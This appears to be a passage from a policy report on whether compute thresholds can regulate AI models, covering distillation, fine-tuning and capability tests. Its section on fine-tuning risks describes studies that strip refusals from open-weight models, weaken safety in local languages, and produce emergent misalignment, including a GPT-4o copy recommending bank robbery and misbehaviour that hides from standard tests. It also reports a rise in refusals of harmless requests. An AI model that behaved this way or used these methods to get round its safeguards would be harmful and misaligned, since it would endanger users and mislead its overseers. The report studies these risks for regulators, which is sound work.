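How outsiders make these estimates helps explain the error. When a company publishes nothing, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute. On models with known totals, the method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method overestimates compute when a developer has better algorithms, because the model scores higher than the curve predicts. Epoch AI warned of this for one Google model, and did not use the method for reasoning models at all.

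Sara Hooker had made the general objection in 2024, when she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models. Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case. Developers can improve a model by removing duplicate text from its training data, changing its architecture, fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and none of these has to add much compute. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with the ones doctors use for low birth weight, which has a direct and well-studied link to harm.

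One of Hooker's examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters. The parameter counts somewhat overstate the gap in compute, because Meta trained the small model on much more text. By the 6PD formula, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold difference is still enough to put two models on opposite sides of a threshold. Hooker also objected that no existing model reached the American threshold, which was true in 2024 but no longer is.

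### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the compute it needed a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, researchers can make such an estimate by putting models on a common scale of ability, combining this with data on training compute, and estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute. They attribute the rest to better software.

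If the rate holds, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP after t years is

C = 10^26 / 6^t

This gives 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The first figure is below the American threshold, and the second is close to the budget SK Telecom set for its national model in South Korea. At this rate, the compute needed to match a model trained at a fixed threshold falls tenfold in about 15 months.

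Small developers may not get the whole sixfold gain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and help more as compute grows. In his invented example, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A gain measured on the largest models could therefore be smaller for a team working at 10^23.

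### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Kaplan's data allow a cleaner comparison because they include several pairs of models with nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. The table gives scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
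| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. Loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the score rose by 22 points. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 22 points is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but still scored below o3.

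Most of that gain came from large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems with checkable answers. In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the extra training behind o1 took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and some of the improvement came from letting the model think for longer.

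The laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it rarely adds enough to push a model over a threshold. A company that pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and used another 10% for reinforcement learning would have a far better model, but its total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the American threshold.

Companies that adapt existing models can also use this method. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, in 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. An unrelated company that did the same to a downloaded model would not become its provider in the EU, because a fifth is below the one-third threshold.

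Epoch AI also reported that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected it to become most of the total. If so, total compute could become a better guide again. So far the growth has not pushed most Claude models over 10^26.

### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers without adding training compute, by using more computation each time someone uses the model. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce hundreds of answers from which a checking program picks the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer improves performance about as much as using 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, where answers are easy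 to check, the estimates are that 100,000 to a million times the usual computation matches 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

At the first of those rates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how many answers someone needs. A 30-billion-parameter model writing 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 30 billion × 1,000 = 6 × 10^13 FLOP. Using a thousand times as much, 6 × 10^16 FLOP, takes one H100 chip two minutes at 50% utilisation and costs about six cents. A company answering a million questions a day would pay $60,000 a day instead of $60, and would probably rather train a bigger model. Someone with 500 difficult questions would pay $30. Extra computation per answer therefore weakens the threshold more for a small group with one demanding purpose than for a mass-market product.

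Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's article finds a large gap between o3 with tools and o3 without them. Its other example is Claude Code, which connects Claude models to files, databases and other software so that they can work as coding assistants.

### Distillation

Distillation comes in two forms, which need different kinds of access to the teacher model.

In the older form, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and everything else very little. Ordinary training text contains only the word that actually came next, but the student in distillation learns from the whole list, which tells it that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not. The training algorithm adjusts the student to reduce

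L = − Σ t(i) × log s(i)

where t(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, s(i) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. L is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A developer needs those probabilities to do this, so it normally needs the teacher's weights.

In the newer form of distillation, the teacher model generates answers and the student model trains on them as ordinary text. This works through a public API or even a chat window. It is especially useful for reasoning, because the teacher's answers can include the intermediate steps. The student trains only on the solutions, so it skips the many failed attempts that a model trained by reinforcement learning makes before it finds good ones.

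DistilBERT, which Epoch AI cites as an early demonstration of the first form, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. Meta distilled its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Microsoft used the second form for phi-4, and text from OpenAI's GPT-4o accounted for about a quarter of the model's pretraining compute.

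DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, gives the clearest public figures on how close students come to their teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Three of the students based on Alibaba's Qwen scored as follows.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
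| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The two larger students come close to R1 in mathematics but fall further behind on the science questions in GPQA, which require knowledge as well as method. The smallest student solves most of MATH-500, yet its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Worked examples seem to teach a way of reasoning more easily than facts, which the student mostly has to learn in its own pretraining. The examples also prepare students for tests of this kind, so the scores give little idea of how they would do on long or unfamiliar tasks.

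DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher. That version scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student. Training the student also took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took 6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 1/13,000 of 10^25.

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reusing an existing model in ways like this can reduce the training compute needed by up to about ten times. This works only if someone else has already trained a good teacher model.

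Distillation has become a diplomatic issue. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

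In the same Reuters report, an unnamed American official said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The published experiments cannot settle the question because they measure what one student model gained from one teacher. Chinese companies also pretrain large models and publish new algorithms, so outsiders cannot easily isolate the effect of distillation.

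A developer in another country, such as a startup in Warsaw, may be breaking a contract if it trains on answers from a closed American model. If it uses answers from an open-weight model instead, it only has to check that the licence allows this. Neither compute thresholds nor the one-third rule distinguishes between these two cases.

### An EU count for a distilled model

Suppose a European developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens of public text and 500 billion tokens generated by a 200-billion-parameter teacher model. The developer keeps the generated tokens private. Under the EU's rules, the student's cumulative compute has two parts.

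Training the student: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10.5 × 10^12) = 1.89 × 10^24 FLOP

Writing the private text: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times below the threshold for systemic risk and 48 times below the American one. Pretraining the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the teacher would be presumed to carry systemic risk. The student would be an ordinary general-purpose model, even if the teacher had taken 10^27 FLOP.

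| Change to the example | Student's total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| The developer publishes the teacher's text | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| The teacher writes ten answers for each one kept | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| The teacher has 2 trillion parameters | 3.9 × 10^24 |

To reach 10^25 operations, the teacher would have to generate about 20 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as the student trained on. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the teacher's size. Companies with closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so a developer that buys the text through an API would have to guess.

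### Who can reach the frontier

Compute still limits who can be first to build such a model. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because a company needs large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Most of this compute is not counted in the total for any one model. A company may need hundreds of trial runs to learn how to train a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, and a developer with a few dozen chips cannot do that many. The smaller developer has to wait for someone to publish the method or for a teacher model to become available.

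Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. Nesov, in the LessWrong thread, supposes that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for its Fable 5 model and that newer methods cut the compute needed to a third. A competitor using those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match its successors. His inputs are guesses, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. A sixfold gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed to reproduce last year's abilities, but this year's best model will probably still come from a developer that used a lot of compute. Epoch AI expected the same in 2025 and thought compute could still help identify models that deserve a closer look, as Heim and Koessler had first proposed.

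The disclosure weakens the idea that a regulator can watch the big data centres and ignore everyone else. The commenter backslashN thought it was bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would have let developers share algorithmic advances openly, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed.

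Countries that adapt foreign models mostly encounter a new ability at this later stage, when reproducing it takes far less compute than any threshold. If the original developer had to file any paperwork, it did so in another country, a year or two before a team in Jakarta or Sofia could reproduce the ability.

### Closing the gaps by amendment

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed fixes to the thresholds when President Biden's executive order was still the main American rule, but most of those fixes would fit the current laws.

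| Technique | Effect on compute or ability | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | General performance rises about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Distillation and other reuse of a model | Saves up to about ten times the compute | Allow for that saving when calculating the total |
| Expansion (enlarging a trained model and training it further) | Saves 20 to 76% | Allow for that saving when calculating the total |
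| Extra computation at the time of use | 100 to 1,000 times more is worth about 100 times more training | Take this computation into account |

If a regulator applied the full tenfold allowance to the European student above, its total would become 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and it would cross the EU's upper threshold. That seems harsh for a model that took less than 5% of its training text from a teacher. A fair allowance would depend on how much the student learned from the teacher, which a token count doesn't show. Expanding an existing model raises a similar problem. Bielik, the Polish model made by enlarging Mistral 7B, took a further 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Adjusting that figure for a saving of 20 to 76% gives between 9 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

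Counting computation at the time of use would be even harder. Developers have to decide whether they are covered before release, and the publisher of an open-weight model does not know how much computation users will use for reasoning.

The 15% threshold is about half the EU's one-third. For a base model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, it would apply from 2.25 trillion tokens of further training, and none of the adaptations from Singapore, Indonesia or Bulgaria comes near that. The rule is also based on general performance, which fine-tuning rarely changes much. Pistillo and Villalobos's chart, however, shows large gains on narrow tasks from fine-tuning that used less than 10% of the original compute. One model in the chart is Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematics, which an amendment aimed at general ability would not have covered.

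Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their conversion rates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, and they call for better experiments. Until those exist, each correction would add an uncertain multiplier to a number that was appealing mainly because anyone could calculate it.

### Forecasts and what happened

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

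| Threshold | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) |

Each cell gives the middle forecast, followed by a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used another method and reached a similar middle figure of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario.

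Kumar and Manning's forecast for the lower threshold looked sound when it could last be checked. It put 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33, which fits the forecast, and could not rule out another 22.

The number of models above the higher threshold is harder to judge. Only two models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was marked speculative, with a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. For 2026, outsiders would have to estimate most training totals from test scores, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such estimates run high. The disclosure also casts doubt on an assumption in Kumar and Manning's forecast, that the largest companies would keep putting their growing supply of chips into ever larger training runs for released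 models. At least one of them has released leading models from smaller runs and used much of its compute elsewhere. The number above 10^26 at the end of 2026 may therefore be nearer 12 than 24, though only the companies could confirm it.

The best models could now slip under 10^26, while that threshold caught only companies that train inefficiently or build on an unusually large scale.

### A line low enough for an ordinary fine-tune

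A threshold would have to be as low as 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP to cover the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10 billion tokens. A threshold that low would apply to any training job that cost more than about $4,000 in chip time.

Such a threshold would cover many other models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 above 10^23 in May 2025, fewer than half of which met its criteria for a notable model. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, each tenfold reduction in the threshold multiplied the number of models by three to five. Extending that pattern to 4 × 10^21 gives roughly 1,500 to 3,000 models for May 2025, compared with 33 above 10^25. This estimate is probably too low, because small models often go unrecorded. It also leaves out most of the models such a threshold would be meant to cover, because Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately.

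A limit set relative to pretraining compute does no better. Ten billion tokens is 1/1,500 of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. If the limit were set at that fraction, a company that updates its customer-service model every month would cross it each time. If developers who fine-tune a model also had to count the base model's compute, the regulator's workload would depend on how many people had fine-tuned each large model.

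Even the lowest of these fixed thresholds would not cover the smallest fine-tuning runs. Training a 70-billion-parameter model for one pass over a thousand examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total, takes 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 1/2,000 of the compute used for the fine-tune above, and it costs about $2 in chip time.

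## What risks can fine-tuning add?

Fine-tuning can give a model new skills, weaken the safeguards its original developer trained into it, change its behaviour in unintended ways, and cause failures that appear only in a particular language or setting. Dangerous new skills seem to be the hardest to add. OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt, assuming a budget of more than a million dollars, and got modest results. Researchers have produced the other three effects with a few thousand examples or fewer, in one case on a laptop.

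### New skills

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train two versions of the model. They trained one on biology problems and gave it a web browser, and trained the other on 264 practice hacking puzzles.

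The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On written questions about biological threats, the released model refused every one and scored zero, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's closed model o3 beat it on all but one of the team's own biology tests, though the two scored about the same on average in separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

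The version fine-tuned for hacking barely improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, that more hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity.

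OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer, but it also had better tools than almost any outsider. A bigger limitation is that the study covers one model from 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

They give no FLOP figure, but the budget allows an estimate. At the chip price used earlier, $1 million buys about 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, or 1 to 4 × 10^23 at the 5 to 20% that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. Just under $10 million, the top of the seven-figure range, buys just under 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Training a model in a narrow skill can cost far less if good examples already exist, as with the distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1.

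### Weakened safeguards

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Wallace and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. They note that others had already published similar versions of many open-weight models. Someone who wants a strong model without safeguards may therefore be able to download one without doing any training.

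Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They trained the models on 1,000 ordinary English questions and answers, which they checked for safety-related content and translated into eight other languages. They compared 357 models, including repeated runs and the six originals, by counting how often each complied with 440 harmful requests, such as asking how to build a bomb.

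The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with the English requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Gemma complied with more than twice as many harmful requests after training on harmless data. Qwen complied with fewer, but the researchers suspect that fine-tuning damaged it, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests. The larger models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, changed less, so the effect may be even smaller in the much larger models that national projects adapt. The team also used strong training settings. With gentler ones, Gemma's rate of complying with harmful requests after training on English data rose to 44.1%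 instead of 65.5%.

Changes in safety did not track changes in general ability, so a developer who checks only that the adapted model still performs its intended task would not notice that it had become easier to misuse.

Hawkins and colleagues do not give token counts. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, which is probably generous, one pass through them with a 4-billion-parameter model took

6 × (4 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP.

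The same training on Llama 3.1 405B would take 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about four million times less than 10^25.

### Unintended changes in behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and others found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks too.

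Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how far the effect extends. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers and asked them 44 other questions. Copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, whichever field the answers came from. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

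Fine-tuning on partly bad data can cause misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, and when three quarters of the code answers were. The effect also depends on which bad examples are used. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad data can produce misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% produces them only 20% of the time.

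These experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by a model. Ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent. Developers who work in smaller languages often rely on machine translation, which adds errors. Hawkins and colleagues used Irish translations, 17% of which native speakers judged inaccurate. Such errors differ from deliberately bad advice, and none of these studies tested whether they can also cause broad misalignment.

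Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect by fine-tuning a misaligned copy on another 120 examples, this time of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing good data with the bad, or training on good data afterwards, can leave misbehaviour that standard tests miss and that reappears in situations resembling the bad training data.

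OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so only an upper estimate of the fine-tuning compute is possible. If the model had 10 trillion active parameters and the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through 6,000 examples would take 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/28,000 of 10^25 FLOP. The real figure is probably much lower.

### Failures in a local language

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe in the language its users speak even if it stays safe in English. In tests by Hawkins and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma generally became more cautious in English after fine-tuning in other languages, but the version fine-tuned on Portuguese data complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did.

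In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in several languages. People and a classifier (a separate model that labels answers as safe or unsafe) judged the answers. By the classifier's count, the share of unsafe answers in Korean rose from 5.2% to 17.9% on average over three runs. The team detected no change in English.

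The Korean rate still rose to about 18% when the researchers replaced the Korean training data with more English and Chinese, so the Korean data did not cause the rise. The classifier also found increases in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which were never in the training data, although nobody has checked its accuracy in those languages. A developer could therefore make a model less safe in a language that was not in the training data.

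The classifier overestimated the problem. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them. Each found an increase, but only 40 to 75% as large as the classifier's. One of the researchers read samples and found no clear increase. After fine-tuning, the classifier also flagged more Korean answers to harmless questions, so it was probably reacting in part to a change in style. Three other automatic judges agreed with human labels in Korean less often than the team's minimum of 80%, and the classifier itself missed that minimum in Swahili. The tools for finding failures may therefore also be less reliable in small languages.

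Both studies mostly used translations of general harmful requests, so they would miss dangers specific to a place, such as bad advice about a locally common medicine. There is much less evidence on these failures.

Adaptation can also make a model safer. Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a few dozen of the original model's own refusals added to the data, five copies of each. In the two runs they report, the rate of unsafe answers in Korean was 6.2%, close to the original model's 5.2%. The rate fell from 6.9% to about 3% in English and from 8.6% to about 6% in Chinese. But the adapted model also refused about 15% of harmless English requests that sounded dangerous, up from 9.6%. The rates come from the classifier, and nobody read these answers to confirm them. Still, the method needed very little extra data, and a developer who knows the local language is well placed to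 write it.

Fine-tuning for the main experiment took about 78 minutes on one Apple laptop. The team cut examples off at 1,024 tokens and trained on them three times, so the run used at most 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP, about one 90-millionth of 10^25 FLOP.

### How much risk comes from the base model?

In the OpenAI study, most of the risk came from the base model. The model's biology scores rose mainly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web, so the training largely gave access to existing knowledge. Removing safeguards likewise matters more when the underlying model is strong. A one-billion-parameter model without safeguards is unlikely to answer questions about pathogens well.

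Bad fine-tuning data triggers emergent misalignment, since correct data of the same kind does not, but the tendency seems to come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after this kind of fine-tuning and found that it strengthened internal patterns associated with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When the researchers strengthened such patterns directly in a well-behaved model, it gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text linked to the patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would score afterward.

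The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data also depends on the base model, as the opposite results for Gemma and Qwen show. A team in Jakarta or Sofia can choose its own data carefully, but it can change what it inherits from the base model only by choosing a different one, and developers seldom publish enough for the team to compare how base models respond to such fine-tuning.

### Should the duties fall on the original developer or the adapter?

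*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines who should be responsible when someone modifies another company's model. It focuses mainly on the EU and the UK, and compares placing duties on the modifier, placing them on the original developer, and relying on ordinary liability law and voluntary guidance.

The argument for regulating the original developers is mostly practical. They are few, they have money and specialists, and they know their own models. The law could require them to test what fine-tuning might do to a model before release, check who their customers are, monitor their API for dangerous fine-tuning, and cut off anyone who attempts it. Those who modify models number at least in the thousands and include individuals and students. They may not know enough about the base model to assess what they have changed, and compliance costs would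 fall hardest on the smallest of them.

Most of these duties assume the original developer still controls the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see the fine-tuning or withdraw access, and Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties would be "impractical for open models". That leaves the developer with a single decision before release. Tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b can inform that decision, but the developer still has to guess what people will do with the model for years afterwards. Strict duties could also persuade companies to forbid modification or stop publishing weights, which would hurt the countries that depend on open models.

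Governments in countries that fine-tune rather than pretrain can usually regulate only those who adapt a model. Even if duties on the original developer are better in principle, another government would have to impose them.

Williams and colleagues recommend duties on original developers first, along with voluntary guidance for everyone. They would regulate modifiers only if evidence of harm builds up, and when they wrote in 2025 they found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace harm to a modification. If it comes to that, they suggest a filter of three questions:

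1. Is the original model already regulated?
2. Has the modifier knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to think the risk could now be unacceptable?

Modifiers who answer yes to the first question and to either of the others would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have dealt with it. Reasons to answer yes to the third question could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. Under the proposal, the compute threshold for modifiers could start as high as 10% of the threshold for original developers. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP, twice what the heavy adaptation in *Thomson* used.

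This filter would cover a company that deliberately removes the safeguards from a regulated model. Criminals would not register, but the authorities could penalise them for failing to. The filter would be much less useful for accidental damage, because it requires action only from those who already have grounds for concern. A bank that fine-tunes a large model on harmless customer-service data could weaken its refusals in Korean without knowing it, and would have no reason to suspect a problem unless it tested the model in Korean.

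### What a FLOP threshold could detect

| Effect | Experiment | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skills | Worst-case training of gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | 10^23 to 10^25, from the budget | Up to 100 times below |
| Unintended behaviour | 6,000 bad answers, GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | At most 3.6 × 10^20, if the assumptions above hold | At least 28,000 times below |
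| Local-language failure | 1,800 harmless examples, Tiny Aya (Nikkumbh and colleagues) | At most 1.1 × 10^17 | At least 90 million times below |
| Weakened safeguards | 1,000 harmless examples, 4-billion-parameter model (Hawkins and colleagues) | About 2.4 × 10^16 | About 400 million times below |

Only an expensive attempt to add skills could come near a threshold. If the base model was trained with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a run at the top of OpenAI's imagined budget would use more than a third of that model's training compute, making the attacker a provider under the EU guidelines. A million-dollar run would also leave traces, because it would mean renting 1,000 chips for about 23 days. But the law would still depend on the attacker to report it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, US and UK approaches rely on compute figures supplied by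 developers, and none has an independent technical way to check whether someone has avoided a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation.

To cover the other three effects, a threshold would have to be around 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 chip at 50% utilisation performs in about 20 seconds. It would apply to practically every fine-tuned model and could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Wang and colleagues trained models on either correct or incorrect answers, in equal numbers and with about the same compute, and only the incorrect answers made the model malicious. In the Korean experiment, the safer version of Tiny Aya took 12% more training steps than the one that lost its safeguards.

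## Could rules be triggered by what a model can do?

Rules could be triggered by what a model can do, and the EU's AI Act already allows this. A capability trigger is a rule that applies when tests show that a model can do specified things, regardless of how much compute its developers used. Tests can distinguish a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad advice from one trained on good advice, which a FLOP count cannot do. But tests of dangerous abilities are hard to run well, and even specialists who have seen a company's private evidence are often unsure how to interpret it. It is easier to test whether a modified model can do something its base model could not.

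### Building a capability trigger

A government that wants a rule for models that could help someone make a biological weapon first has to decide which ability it is worried about. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, do this. They ask specialists to work out how an attack might unfold and where a novice would get stuck. If the novice would lack laboratory skill, the ability to test is guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure.

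The government then needs a test. Exam questions are quick to run but show little about what a person could do with the answers. A "bottleneck" test checks whether the model has the particular skill novices lack. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of the whole sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Simulations give the strongest evidence but take the longest and need more staff than most regulators have.

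Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which specialists call elicitation. The same weights can score very differently depending on the instructions, the tools and the time the model has to think. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts for each benchmark, one for unoptimised agents and one for agents with better tools and prompts. If a law names a test without specifying how much effort testers must put into elicitation, the score partly reflects how hard they tried. Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer scores as badly as one that doesn't know.

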